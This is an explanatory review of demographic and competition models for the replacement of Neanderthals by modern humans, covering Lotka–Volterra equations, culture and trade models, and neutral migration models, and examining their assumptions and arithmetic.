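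Degioanni and colleagues tested the effects of war and epidemics by lowering adult survival by 10%, and the population collapsed almost at once. They argue that a deadly disease would have eliminated the Neanderthals faster than the archaeological record suggests. But the test is weak evidence against occasional epidemics, because it kept adult survival low year after year, whereas an epidemic usually passes and leaves survivors who can rebuild the population.

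Degioanni and colleagues suggest that hunger could have lowered young women's fertility. In large mammals, the fertility of first-time mothers is one of the first things to decline when food is short, and animal bones from southern France suggest that Neanderthals there may have been underfed. The hunger could have come from a worsening climate or from competition with modern humans. In the news release, they say they set out to identify how the Neanderthals disappeared, not why.

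Currie and Meneganzin point out that whatever lowered Neanderthal fertility must also explain why it fell only after some 400,000 years in Europe. If the cause was climate, modern humans in Europe should have suffered too, though immigration from Africa may have made up their losses. Every model that simply assumes a small difference in births or deaths, including those of Flores and Zubrow, also leaves the cause and timing of that difference unexplained.

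### Why a small loss need not be fatal

If a population's births exactly balance its deaths and neither responds to its size, any constant loss will eventually eliminate it, whether it consists of Neanderthals or modern humans. Such a population is also much too fragile to be realistic. In the simulations by Degioanni and colleagues, 26% of runs ended in extinction even with no fall in fertility. If Neanderthals had faced that risk every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 400.

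Neanderthals lasted about 200,000 years, so something must have corrected their numbers. Even if their population had grown or shrunk tenfold in that time, its average growth rate would have been within about 0.001% a year of zero. Fixed birth and death rates wouldn't balance that closely by luck. When numbers fell, the survivors probably had more food each, and so either had more children or lost fewer of them.

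A population's capacity to recover is large compared with the differences in these models. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, calculated that ordinary hunter-gatherer birth and death rates produce growth of about 0.8% a year, or 22% per generation, when nothing limits the population. Suppose that growth falls steadily as the land fills, from 0.8% a year when it is almost empty to zero when it is full. An extra loss of 0.02% a year, roughly the effect of the 2.7% fall in young women's fertility, would then make the population only 2.5% smaller, and a loss of 0.18% a year would make it 23% smaller. In both cases the population would then stop declining. Only a loss of more than 0.8% a year would lead to extinction, unless the population was small enough to die out by chance.

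A competitor can prevent this recovery by eating the food that becomes available, so the small loss continues generation after generation. Small differences in births and deaths are thus a good explanation for one population replacing another, but a poor one for a population declining on its own. This weakens the argument by Degioanni and colleagues that modern humans need not have been involved in the Neanderthals' disappearance.

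In *Demography and the extinction of European Neanderthals* (2011), Bent Sørensen tested a population model against the Neanderthals' long survival as well as their disappearance. The model follows their population year by year from about 260,000 years ago, with births, several causes of death, and a changing climate and supply of prey. He varied the most uncertain settings and later let people move between northern, central and southern Europe. With the settings that gave plausible results for the first 210,000 years, the model also predicted that Neanderthals would survive the last ice age, even while competing with modern humans for food, according to the abstract reproduced by the blogger Dienekes in *Neandertals did not go extinct due to climate or starvation* (2011).

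Sørensen concluded that neither climate nor starvation caused the Neanderthals' disappearance. Roberts and Bricher report that he suspected an infectious disease brought by modern humans, but this was a conjecture. His result doesn't contradict the ratio formula, since competition for food changes the ratio only if it harms one side more than the other. But it makes it harder to believe that the Neanderthals were always so close to collapse that any slight setback would have eliminated them.

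### Can anyone measure the difference?

Differences of this size are far too small for fossils to show. For the gap between infant survival of 72.0% and 71.7% to be even twice the typical sampling error, researchers would need complete records of nearly 200,000 births in each population. Shultz and colleagues add that a small overall advantage could be the combined effect of hundreds of minute genetic features, none of them visible to archaeologists. The failure to find an obvious superiority in modern humans is therefore not evidence against a difference of 5% per generation.

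But nobody has positive evidence for that 5% either. It comes from dividing 9.2 by an assumed period of 5,000 years, so it is only the difference that would have been needed if births and deaths alone caused the replacement. If the overlap in France and northern Spain lasted only 1,400 years, the required difference rises to 0.66% a year, most of the 0.8% that Vaesen and colleagues calculate for unrestricted growth. A difference that large is hard to explain by slightly better survival, so either modern humans started at well above 1% of the total population, or something else, such as continued immigration, helped them.

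The difference did not have to be constant. The formula depends on the average difference, so an advantage of 0.36% a year that existed only half of the time would have the same effect as a steady 0.18%. If Neanderthals sometimes had the advantage, the gains and losses would partly cancel out. The modern humans of Ranis, who left no lasting population in Europe, had no dependable advantage there.

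Neves uses the same arithmetic to argue against any lasting advantage in the Levant, and prefers a model in which neither population had one. Modern humans and Neanderthals alternately occupied caves in Israel over a very long time, and he concludes that even a 1% advantage per generation would have eliminated the Neanderthals too soon. Over 50,000 years, that advantage would have changed the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals more than 400-million-fold. But his calculation assumes that the two populations lived side by side and that any advantage always belonged to modern humans. If they took turns in the region, or if the advantage shifted between them as the climate changed, both could have lasted there for tens of thousands of years despite differences much larger than 1%.

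## Models of competition for the same food

When two populations share a food supply, the growth of each depends on the numbers of both. The standard equations for this come from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked them out separately in the 1920s. For Neanderthals and modern humans they are:

dN/dt = r₁N × [1 − (N + αH)/K₁]

dH/dt = r₂H × [1 − (H + βN)/K₂]

N is the number of Neanderthals in a region and H is the number of modern humans. dN/dt and dH/dt are the speeds at which those numbers change. r₁ and r₂ are the two populations' growth rates when the region is almost empty, and K₁ and K₂ are the region's carrying capacities for each population living alone.

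The competition coefficients α and β measure how strongly each population limits the other's growth. α is the effect of one more modern human on Neanderthal growth, divided by the effect of one more Neanderthal. If everyone eats the same food in the same amounts, α is 1. If half of a modern human's food is a kind Neanderthals don't use, α is 0.5. α is above 1 if a modern human harms Neanderthals more than another Neanderthal would, perhaps by driving them off good hunting grounds. β is the same measure for the effect of Neanderthals on modern humans.

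### Exclusion, coexistence and dependence on starting numbers

The outcome depends on whether a few members of one population can increase in a region that the other has already filled. Modern humans can do so if K₂ is greater than βK₁, and Neanderthals can if K₁ is greater than αK₂. If only one population can do this, it excludes the other. If both can, they coexist. If neither can, which one survives depends on the starting numbers.

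| K₁ (Neanderthals) | K₂ (modern humans) | α and β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 1 | Modern humans exclude Neanderthals |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.5 | Coexistence of 533 Neanderthals and 933 modern humans |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.5 | Depends on starting numbers |

In the first example, a population of 1,000 Neanderthals has stopped growing, but the region still has room for 50 more modern humans. The newcomers therefore increase at about 5% of their maximum rate. Once the total passes 1,000, Neanderthal deaths exceed births until no Neanderthals remain. The result is the same whether 10 or 500 modern humans arrive.

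This kind of exclusion can be very slow. If both populations could grow by 0.8% a year on empty land, the rate that Vaesen and colleagues calculated for hunter-gatherers, the growth-rate difference in this example is about 0.04% a year, so modern humans would take about 24,000 years to go from 1% to 99% of the total population. Even with an 8% higher carrying capacity, the most that Froehle and Churchill's energy estimates imply, replacement would take about 15,000 years. To finish in 5,000 years, modern humans would need a carrying capacity about 26% higher than the Neanderthals'.

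In the second example, modern humans have a carrying capacity 20% higher than the Neanderthals', but the two populations share only half of their food, giving a competition coefficient of 0.5. Neanderthals fall from 1,000 to 533 and then level off. To eliminate them, modern humans would need a carrying capacity of more than 2,000, twice that of the Neanderthals. Most isotope evidence suggests that the two populations ate similar food, so a coefficient close to 1 is more plausible than 0.5, though the evidence can't give an exact value.

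In the third example, each population harms the other more than it harms itself. If 100 modern humans arrive among 1,000 Neanderthals, the modern humans die out, even though the land could support more of them. If 500 arrive at once, both populations shrink at first, but the Neanderthals shrink faster and eventually disappear. The two populations balance at 640 Neanderthals and 240 modern humans, but a slight excess of either leads to the loss of the other.

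Competition for food alone rarely produces this third outcome, because two groups that eat the same things seldom take more food from each other than from their own members. Conflict or exclusion from good sites can produce it. Roberts and Bricher call these effects interference and model them separately, by subtracting from each population's growth a term proportional to the product of the two population sizes, N × H. In this model, a small group living among many hostile neighbours suffers far more harm per person than its neighbours do.

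### Flores and the size of the advantage

Flores used a simpler model in 1998. Both populations live on the same food and have the same birth rate, which falls as their combined number rises. The only difference is that the modern human death rate is *s* times the Neanderthal rate, with *s* slightly below 1. This is equivalent to setting both competition coefficients at 1 and giving modern humans a slightly higher carrying capacity, so the Neanderthals always disappear. Flores also added a steady inflow of modern humans, which did not change the result.

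He did not measure *s* but calculated it from the time the Neanderthals took to disappear, using this formula:

extinction time = average lifetime / (1 − *s*)

The value of 1 − *s* is 0.008 for an average lifetime of 40 years and an extinction time of 5,000 years, and 0.003 for 30 years and 10,000 years. His range of 0.992 to 0.997 for *s* follows from these values, as does the 0.3–0.8% difference in death rates. That difference is too small because his extinction time covers only part of the decline.

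Flores derived the difference from the extinction time, so the model's agreement with that time is not evidence that the difference existed. He looked for independent support in an account of toolmaking in which a Neanderthal flint knife took 111 blows in four stages and an early modern human one took 251 in nine. That is 27.8 blows per stage against 27.9, a ratio of 0.995, which he called "curiously close" to *s*. But nothing connects blows per stage with death rates, and he could equally well have compared the total number of blows, which differs by a factor of more than two.

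The model also leaves out interbreeding, chance and climate change, and its food supply is fixed. Faria (2000) used three equations, one of them for the food supply, and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Roberts and Bricher, he examined competition, genocide, disease and interbreeding and found none of them sufficient to explain the extinction. They object that his finding of coexistence may result from how he built the equations, since it is unclear whether archaeological data support the values that allow it. They also note that prey does not seem to have become much scarcer in this period, so a fixed food supply is a reasonable simplification.

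### Culture that depends on numbers

Flores assumes that modern humans had an advantage from the start and kept it. In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016), William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki tried to explain how an advantage could arise between two populations with the same abilities. To the Lotka–Volterra equations for each population, they added a culture level, a single number that represents skills and technology, such as the range of tools, the quality of clothing and the organisation of the economy.

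In their model, culture and population size reinforce each other. A larger population has more people to invent things and pass on skills, so its culture level rises. Once the culture level crosses a threshold, the carrying capacity jumps, because better tools and clothing let the same land feed more people. The population then grows, which helps it maintain its culture.

Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano (2026), in *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, give values for a closely related model, which they use mainly to study how populations spread across a map. Only the ratios between the carrying capacities and the threshold matter, so the values can be scaled to a region that supports 2,000 people with a simple culture and 5,000 with an advanced one. Half of the people have the relevant skills, so the advanced culture, which requires 1,300 skilled people, needs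 a population of 2,600.

A population living alone in this region has two stable states. With a simple culture, it levels off at 2,000 people, which is 600 below the threshold. With an advanced culture, it levels off at 5,000, more than enough to keep its skills. Two populations with identical abilities could therefore remain in different states for thousands of years. Low numbers would be both a cause and a result of the simpler culture, which fits Currie and Meneganzin's argument that demography can't be separated from whatever kept a population small.

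Kumata and colleagues set both competition coefficients at 0.5. If both populations have a simple culture, they coexist at about 1,333 each. If only modern humans have an advanced culture, 5,000 of them reduce Neanderthal growth as much as 2,500 extra Neanderthals would. The land can support only 2,000 Neanderthals, so they die out. The equations are symmetrical, so Neanderthals with an advanced culture would exclude modern humans with a simple one.

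### How a small group can win

Suppose 200 modern humans enter a region with 2,000 Neanderthals. The newcomers bring an advanced culture from a larger population elsewhere, but 200 people can't maintain it indefinitely. Their culture level starts at 5,000, meaning the level 5,000 people could maintain. Every year it moves 0.1% of the way towards the level their actual numbers can maintain.

At first, the newcomers live as if the region could support 5,000 of them. The Neanderthals slow the newcomers' growth only from 0.8% to about 0.6% a year. The newcomers outnumber the Neanderthals after roughly 380 years, and after about 520 years they number 2,600, enough to keep the advanced culture permanently. By then the newcomers' culture level has fallen to about 3,400, still above the threshold. The last Neanderthal dies somewhat less than 4,000 years after the newcomers arrive.

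If the newcomers lose their skills four times as fast, at 0.4% a year, they fall below the threshold after about 180 years, when they number about 600. Their carrying capacity drops to 2,000, and the two populations coexist at 1,333 each. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki similarly found that exclusion was more likely when populations grew quickly compared with cultural change.

The newcomers also need a high enough starting culture level. With the slower loss of skills, 200 people need a level of at least about 3,600. If they arrive with a level of 2,000, the same as the Neanderthals', they never gain an advantage. A smaller founding group takes longer to reach 2,600. Ten founders would need nearly 500 years more than 200 would, and would lose the advanced culture before they got there.

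Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction* correctly reports the main result, that a small modern human population could completely displace a larger Neanderthal one. But Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki describe the Neanderthal population as large only relative to the modern human one. With enough people, the Neanderthals could have maintained an advanced culture themselves.

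Modern humans could also exclude Neanderthals without a head start in culture if they were better at learning. Suppose that they needed only 1,200 people to maintain the advanced culture, while Neanderthals still needed 2,600. A few modern humans who arrived with a simple culture would increase towards 1,333, cross their lower threshold on the way, and then exclude the Neanderthals. In this version, neither the founders' numbers nor their starting culture affects the outcome. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki also considered competition coefficients that change with the difference in culture. The more advanced population then takes more of its rival's food as its lead grows, which also makes exclusion more likely.

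Feldman told Stanford News (2016) that no genetic change was necessary to explain the modern human advantage. The model shows that the advantage could have arisen without one, but it requires a cultural difference between the two groups at the time of contact, and most of the archaeological evidence for such a difference dates from later.

The link between population size and culture is also uncertain. Fogarty et al. (2017) argue that it is affected by cognitive capacity and is less simple than researchers had assumed. If each person has already learned as much as they can, a larger population may not have a more advanced culture. Contact between groups also matters, since 2,600 people in isolated valleys may preserve fewer skills than 1,000 who meet every year.

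### Why didn't Neanderthals copy?

Neanderthals who met people with better tools could have learned to make those tools. *Cultural Competition May Account for Neanderthal Extinction* (Archaeology, 2016) reports that the researchers did not know why Neanderthals hadn't done so. Kumata and colleagues leave this possibility out of their equations, in which each population learns only from its own members.

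Copying would change the result. If the 2,000 Neanderthals in the example adopted the whole advanced culture when the newcomers arrived, they would need only about 60 years to grow to 2,600. Both populations would then have a carrying capacity of 5,000 and would settle at about 3,333 each. Neanderthals would have been better able than the newcomers to keep the new skills, because they were ten times as numerous.

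Small numbers are a poor explanation for why Neanderthals didn't adopt modern humans' skills. If 200 modern humans could keep their skills for long enough to multiply, 2,000 Neanderthals with the same ability to learn could have kept them too. A better explanation is that Neanderthals rarely had the chance to learn them. Learning to make a fitted garment or a good spear may take years of practice beside an expert, which hostile groups, or groups without a common language, wouldn't have provided. The two populations interbred, so some people must have met, but a few meetings need not have passed on a whole way of life.

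Another possible reply is that Neanderthals learned less well, but this abandons the claim that the two populations had equal abilities. Some Neanderthals may have acquired similar skills. If they made the Châtelperronian, they had blades, bone tools and ornaments, and still disappeared. That would suggest that these skills did not raise their carrying capacity enough to save them, or came too late.

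### Trade and specialisation

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki don't specify which skills raised the carrying capacity. Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2005), in *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion*, proposed trade and the division of labour. In their economic model, two populations compete, and the one that hunts less efficiently or supplies less labour normally dies out. When modern humans in the model specialised and exchanged goods, they could outcompete Neanderthals even if they were biologically less efficient.

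Suppose that a skilled modern human hunter can bring home 10 kilograms of meat by hunting all week, and an unskilled one 4. If each spends half the week hunting and half making clothes and tools, together they get 7 kilograms. If the skilled hunter hunts all week while the other makes clothes and tools for both, they get 10. A pair of Neanderthals who are each 20% better at hunting than their modern human counterparts, but who both split their week between the two jobs, get only 8.4.

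If the extra meat raises the carrying capacity in proportion, the same land can support 19% more modern humans than Neanderthals. With identical diets and a maximum growth rate of 0.8% a year, modern humans would go from 1% to 99% of the total population in about 6,600 years. That is close to the time available in Europe as a whole, but too long for the shorter overlap in France and northern Spain.

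Catching more meat per day doesn't guarantee that the land will support more people, since hunters can use up the herds. But specialised hunters could still feed their families after game had become too scarce for everyone else to live on, so they could exclude a rival population even if the total number of people never rose.

The press release on Newswise says that modern humans were the first to exploit this competitive edge, and The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005) describes trade and specialisation as the proposed reason *Homo sapiens* displaced earlier humans. The model can't establish either point, because it assumes that only one side traded. There is little archaeological evidence for such a difference at the time of contact. *Coevolutionary Investments in Human Speech and Trade* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2006) later connected trade with the emergence of language. If Neanderthals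 lacked comparable speech, this would explain why only modern humans traded, but that lack is at least as hard to demonstrate as a lack of trade.

### Fire and cooking

Cooking can also let the same prey support more people. In *Modeling the role of fire and cooking in the competitive exclusion of Neanderthals*, Goldfield, Booton and Marston (2018) adapted the Lotka–Volterra equations to include each population's energy needs. They asked whether the Neanderthals' heavier bodies, which needed more energy, could alone explain their extinction, and what difference fire use might have made.

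In such a model, energy needs affect competition through the carrying capacity. The 5–8% advantage from lighter bodies would eventually let modern humans exclude Neanderthals, but this would take 15,000 to 24,000 years. The replacement in Europe was much faster, so something else must have increased modern humans' advantage.

Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Neanderthal Cooking*, a report on an earlier version of the work, explains that cooking provides more calories from the same food and kills bacteria. To shorten replacement to 5,000 years, cooking would have to give modern humans roughly 17–20% more usable energy than it gave Neanderthals. Modern humans would have to cook much more often than Neanderthals, since Neanderthals who cooked just as often would get the same benefit.

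Neanderthals certainly used fire at some times and places. Henry (2017), in *Neanderthal Cooking and the Costs of Fire*, describes the record as patchy and suggests that people may have made fires only when the benefits outweighed the effort. The two populations may still have differed in how often they used fire, but this account reduces the advantage that a modeller can assign to cooking. If Neanderthals went without fire where fuel was scarce, modern humans who cooked there had to spend time and energy collecting it. Modellers therefore need the energy gained from cooking minus the energy spent on fuel, which nobody has measured for either population.

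### When a Neanderthal majority would have mattered

In models like those of Flores and of Goldfield, Booton and Marston, a Neanderthal majority delays replacement but doesn't prevent it. Modern humans can increase even when Neanderthals are as numerous as the land can support, so every founding population large enough to avoid dying out by chance eventually takes over. The same is true if trade raises the modern human carrying capacity and both populations eat the same food. If their diets differ enough for them to coexist, the final numbers don't depend on the starting numbers.

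If each population harms the other more than itself, a majority protects Neanderthals only against newcomers who arrive once and in small numbers. In the earlier example with coefficients of 1.5, 100 modern humans die out among 1,000 Neanderthals. Continued immigration can reverse this outcome. With a maximum growth rate of 0.8% a year, modern human deaths exceed births by the most when there are about 120 modern humans and 820 Neanderthals. The difference is then only 0.12 people a year, or three per generation. If slightly more than three immigrants arrive each generation, the modern human population grows past this point and displaces the Neanderthals.

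In the culture model, a resident majority slows the newcomers' growth, which gives them more time to lose their skills. This can decide the outcome when the founding group is very small or its culture is only just above the threshold. Continuing immigration, which Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki left out, would also weaken the majority's protection, because new arrivals would bring fresh skills and move the group closer to the number it needs.

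The failure of early modern human groups in Europe, such as the one at Ranis, fits a model in which hostile neighbours outnumbered them and another in which they lost skills before they could multiply. A small group could equally have died out through bad luck or cold. The later success of modern humans is just as hard to explain. Roberts and Bricher ran four versions of their model, each with a different explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance, and the Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years in all four.

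## Replacement without any advantage: chance and one-way migration

Most models of competition give modern humans some advantage, such as a lower death rate or a more advanced culture, and then calculate how long the Neanderthals last. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, modelled the two populations with no advantage on either side, and the Neanderthals still disappeared. According to Bangor Daily News' *Humans didn't outsmart the Neanderthals. We just outlasted them* (2017), Kolodny had wanted to calculate how large the modern human advantage was, and first needed a baseline without it.

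### How the model works

The model has two regions, Africa and Europe, with the Levant counted as part of Europe. Each region has room for a fixed number of bands and is always full. At the start, every band in Africa is modern human and every band in Europe is Neanderthal.

The simulation then repeatedly picks a band at random to die out and gives its territory to a daughter group of another randomly picked band in the same region. Occasionally, a daughter group from Africa reaches Europe and becomes a candidate for the empty territory. If Europe has room for N bands, the newcomers have a 1 in N chance of getting the territory, and otherwise they die out. Bands may compete for land or even fight, but their species has no effect on who wins. The model leaves out interbreeding.

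Suppose Europe has 100 bands, one of them modern human. Apart from a small boost from further migration, modern humans are as likely to lose a territory as to gain one. The number of modern human bands fluctuates and usually soon falls back to zero. But if the process runs for long enough, all the bands in Europe will descend from one of these original 100, and each has a 1% chance of being that ancestor.

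One-way migration makes the eventual replacement of Neanderthals certain, however rarely migrants arrive and even if Africa has fewer bands than Europe. If modern humans die out in Europe, later migrants can start again, but Neanderthals live nowhere else, so they cannot return once they die out there.

The time to replacement depends heavily on how many bands Europe can hold. If it can hold N bands, a migrant group has a 1 in N chance of settling and then a 1 in N chance of founding the line that takes over, so on average about N² groups must arrive before one succeeds. That is 10,000 groups for 100 bands and 40,000 for 200. In the simulations, the number of steps to replacement also grew with the square of N. But each step replaces only one band, so doubling N also doubles the steps needed for every territory to change hands once. Measured in changes per territory, replacement therefore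 takes only twice as long when N doubles.

### Migration in both directions

Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate to Africa. Either population can then take over both regions, and their relative sizes affect which one does. If each band is equally likely to send out migrants, the odds in favour of the larger population are roughly the square of the size ratio.

Suppose Africa has three times as many bands as Europe and so sends out three times as many migrant groups. A modern human group that settles in Europe is also three times as likely to take over eventually as a Neanderthal group that settles in Africa, because it has a third as many bands to displace. Together these effects give modern humans odds of 9 to 1, the square of the population ratio, or a 90% chance. If the two populations had shared one region from the start, the odds would have been only 3 to 1. The true odds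 for separate regions are slightly below the square, because the larger population's head start shrinks once both regions hold both species.

Neanderthals could in principle have made up for small numbers by migrating more. In one set of simulations, Europe had 50 bands and Africa 500. When each Neanderthal band was ten times as likely as an African band to send out migrants, so that equal numbers travelled in each direction, Neanderthals won only about 10% of the time. They needed to be 100 times as likely to migrate to have an even chance of winning.

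These results assume that Africa had the larger population. Kolodny and Feldman base this assumption on genetic, archaeological and environmental evidence, but acknowledge that some archaeologists think much of Africa was thinly populated at the time.

### The test against the record

To compare the model with the archaeological record, Kolodny and Feldman measured how long the two populations coexisted in each simulation, from the last time modern humans made up 10% of Europe's bands to the last time they reached 90%. They took the real period of coexistence to be 12,000 years, and rejected the model if 12,000 years fell among the shortest 5% of the simulated periods.

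With 5,000 people in 100 bands of 50, they would reject the model only if a territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years, or about 24 times in 12,000 years. For comparison, they cite replacement rates of 2–30% per generation among groups in recent traditional societies, or once every 83 to 1,250 years. Those groups were mostly settled farmers and had hundreds or thousands of members, so they are a poor guide to Ice Age bands.

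The 12,000-year figure now looks too long. Djakovic and colleagues put the overlap across Europe at 5,000 to 6,000 years, or up to 14,000 if modern humans really lived at Grotte Mandrin. Early groups such as the one at Ranis probably made up far less than 10% of Europe's population, so the period that matches Kolodny and Feldman's definition may be closer to the 1,400 to 2,900 years estimated for France and northern Spain. In the model with 100 bands, replacement still takes about 24 changes per territory, so a shorter overlap requires faster turnover. The table scales the 12,000-year result accordingly.

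| Period of coexistence (years) | Slowest turnover that passes the test | Chance of replacement per 25-year generation |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Once in 500 years | 5% |
| 5,000 | Once in 210 years | 12% |
| 2,900 | Once in 120 years | 21% |
| 1,400 | Once in 58 years | 43% |

An overlap of 5,000 years keeps the model within the range of the recent societies, but one of 1,400 years does not. The number of bands matters just as much. Kolodny and Feldman get the same 500-year threshold for a population of 50,000, but only by assuming groups of 500. Dividing the same population into bands of 50 would give 1,000 bands and require about ten times as many changes per territory. Each territory would have to change hands every 50 years to fit a 12,000-year overlap, and every 12 years to fit one of 2,900 years.

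The model also assumes that another band immediately fills any territory left empty. It therefore can't explain what happened in regions such as the Carpathians, if Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues are right that Neanderthals had disappeared there before modern humans arrived.

Passing the test only weakly supports the model, because the test checks only whether the real replacement was implausibly fast. The model passes if more than about 5% of the simulated replacements were at least as fast as the real one. Bangor Daily News reported that Neanderthals died out within 12,000 years in the vast majority of cases, but the test does not require this.

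The test also leaves out the time before modern humans gained a lasting foothold, which is by far the longest part of the process. In the main simulations, one migrant group arrived for every ten bands that died out. With 100 bands, each dying out once in 500 years on average, one group arrives every 50 years. At that rate, the model's equations give an average of about 550,000 years from the first arrival to the last Neanderthal. Even if a group arrives every five years, the highest rate possible in the model with that band turnover, the average is about 80,000 years.

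A long wait is not necessarily a flaw in the model, since modern humans had reached the Levant by about 130,000 years ago and several early groups in Europe failed. But it means the model can't explain why the replacement happened around 40,000 years ago rather than tens of thousands of years earlier or later.

### Bands in a line

In the basic model, a band in Portugal can send a daughter group to an empty valley in Romania. Kolodny and Feldman therefore tried a second version in which only neighbours can fill a vacancy. They arranged Europe's bands in ten parallel lines, each starting from a territory that always belongs to modern humans. Neanderthals and modern humans compete only at the border between them, which shifts one territory at a time.

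With 100 bands in total, the typical territory changed hands 28 times before the Neanderthals disappeared, about the same as in the basic model. With 500 bands, it changed hands 694 times, because the time until they disappear grows with the square of the length of the line. Fitting 694 changes into 12,000 years would require one every 17 years. Nearly all of these changes were between bands of the same species. A typical territory passed between Neanderthals and modern humans only 3.5 times with 100 bands and 14.5 times with 500, so even a well-dated cave might show few alternations.

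Kolodny and Feldman admit that they chose ten lines "somewhat arbitrarily" and that the results are highly sensitive to this choice. The choice is also important for the main published argument against their model.

### Chance compared with a small advantage

Shultz and colleagues used their single line of bands, usually starting with 50 of each species, to compare replacement by chance with replacement by a small advantage. They asked which better fits the record in its speed, reliability, path and required starting conditions.

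Shultz and colleagues argue that chance is too slow to explain the replacement. In their model, the border between the two species moves about once in the average lifetime of a band. If neither side has an advantage, the border has to move 50 × 50 = 2,500 times on average before one species disappears. If modern humans win 55% of the contests at the border, it moves only about 500 times. If the replacement took 10,000 years, bands would have lasted an average of four years under pure chance and 20 years with the advantage. Shultz and colleagues argue that a band that lasts four years can't raise a single generation of children.

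This conclusion depends on putting all 100 bands in one line. If the bands stand in ten lines of ten, with five of each species in every line, replacement by pure chance takes an average of only 25 border moves per line, and bands could last 400 years. Winning 55% of contests only reduces the average to about 23 moves. In the single long line, even the 55% advantage is too slow if the overlap was only 5,000 years, since bands could last only ten years each for replacement to finish in time. Modern humans would have to win 60% of contests to bring that back to 20 years. The speed argument is therefore strong only if bands competed along a long, narrow front, and nobody knows whether they did.

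An advantage also makes replacement more likely. With equal starting numbers and no advantage, modern humans replace the Neanderthals half of the time. The formula puts their chance at 88% if they win 51% of contests and 98% if they win 52%. Shultz and colleagues point out that modern humans also replaced Denisovans and archaic humans in Africa. If each replacement had even odds, the probability of all three would be one in eight. That isn't small enough to rule out chance, and it would be higher if modern humans had outnumbered each of the other populations.

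Chance and advantage should also leave different archaeological traces. Under chance alone, the border wanders, and Neanderthals make long, deep advances into modern human territory before they disappear, whereas they make almost none if modern humans have an advantage of 55%. Shultz and colleagues therefore expect a neutral replacement to have left Neanderthal tools and bones in Africa, where nobody has found any. They cite genetic evidence that people moved from Europe back to the Horn of Africa around 30,000 years ago, which suggests the route was open.

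The Levant fossils fit chance better, because they suggest that Neanderthals replaced earlier modern humans there and that the border apparently moved towards Africa at least once. Shultz and colleagues concentrate on the period after 50,000 years ago and suggest that modern humans may have gained their advantage only later. That is possible, but their focus excludes the clearest known case of Neanderthals gaining territory.

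Kolodny and Feldman propose a similar test for Europe, which is to look for signs that modern humans became a large part of the population and then declined sharply before eventually taking over. This happened in some neutral simulations, but it would be very unlikely if modern humans had a strong advantage. A steady increase in modern humans in the archaeological record would be less informative, because many neutral simulations also look like a steady conquest in their final phase. The failure of small groups such as the one at Ranis doesn't help to decide the question, because a few newcomers can easily die out even if they have an advantage.

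### How small is too small to matter?

An advantage has little effect if it is smaller than about 1/N, where N is the number of competing bands or people. Among 100 bands, a single modern human band with no advantage has a 1% chance that its descendants will eventually replace all the others. By the standard formula for this kind of process, an advantage of 1% raises that chance to about 1.6%. An advantage of 5% raises it to 4.8%, so about 95% of such bands would still eventually leave no descendants.

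Kolodny and Feldman apply the rule to people as well as bands. In a population of about 10,000, chance would outweigh any advantage of 0.01% or less. They think contact was local and involved only hundreds or thousands of people at a time, which could raise this limit to 0.1% or even 1%. They conclude that Neanderthals would probably have disappeared even if they had the advantage, unless it was very large.

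"Very large" is misleading here. If Neanderthals had a 5% advantage among 100 bands, each modern human band that settled would have only a 0.04% chance of taking over, 26 times lower than if neither side had an advantage. One-way migration would still make replacement certain eventually, but it would take far longer than the already long time needed without an advantage.

Replacement in 5,000 years needs a difference of about 5% per generation. A difference that small would be invisible in fossils, but it is well above the level at which chance would outweigh it. The rule therefore doesn't imply that chance explains whatever archaeologists can't see.

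Kolodny and Feldman argue that the replacement itself is not evidence of a difference between the two populations, though they do not claim that the populations were equal. Kolodny told the Bangor Daily News that a football fan who learns that the Super Bowl was rigged needn't conclude that the winning team played badly, but should feel differently about the result.

Kolodny and Feldman also question the evidence that a more advanced culture caused the replacement. Art and complex tools became much more common in Europe around the time the two populations met, and they suggest that contact and migration into new lands could have caused this change. In Siberia, East Asia and the landmass that then joined Australia and New Guinea, the full range of these innovations appeared only 10,000 to 20,000 years later. If modern humans spread that far without the innovations, they did not need them to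 spread.

### Neutral models with interbreeding

Neves and Serva (2011), in *Extremely rare interbreeding events can explain Neanderthal DNA in modern humans*, built a neutral model of the Levant in which the two populations share one area and sometimes exchange members. The total number of people, N, stays constant. Each child's chance of being born into a population equals that population's share of the total in the previous generation. A population's chance of being the one that survives is therefore its starting share. If *x* is the modern human share at the start, one of the two disappears after an average of:

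−2N × [*x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*)] generations

For two equal populations, this is about 1.4N generations. With 1,000 people and 20 years to a generation, it comes to 28,000 years.

Neves and Serva asked how much interbreeding would leave people outside Africa with 1–4% Neanderthal DNA, the estimate at the time. They ran about 140 million simulations with random starting shares and random rates of exchange, and kept the million in which Neanderthals disappeared and left that much DNA. The most likely rate was one pair of people exchanged every 77 generations, though the average was one pair every 12. In a smaller sample of successful runs, modern humans made up 64% of the starting population on average, so they were usually already the majority when they replaced Neanderthals by chance.

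In Neves and Serva's successful runs, the Neanderthals lasted an average of 0.58N generations. They set this equal to the 130,000 years in which the two populations are supposed to have alternated in caves in Israel, and got a population, N, of about 11,200. Because they assumed the long coexistence, it can't count as evidence for the model. Their one prediction that geneticists could test is that the last Neanderthals of the Middle East should have carried much more than 1–4% modern human DNA.

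Neves then gave modern humans an advantage in the same model. An advantage of 1% per generation eliminated the Neanderthals in 11,000 to 20,000 years, depending on the starting shares, and an advantage of 20% eliminated them in 600 to 1,000 years. Faster replacement leaves less time for interbreeding, so exchanges have to be more frequent to leave the same amount of DNA. In a population of 1,000, the most likely rate of exchange rises to one pair every 36 generations with a 1% advantage and one pair every two generations with a 20% advantage.

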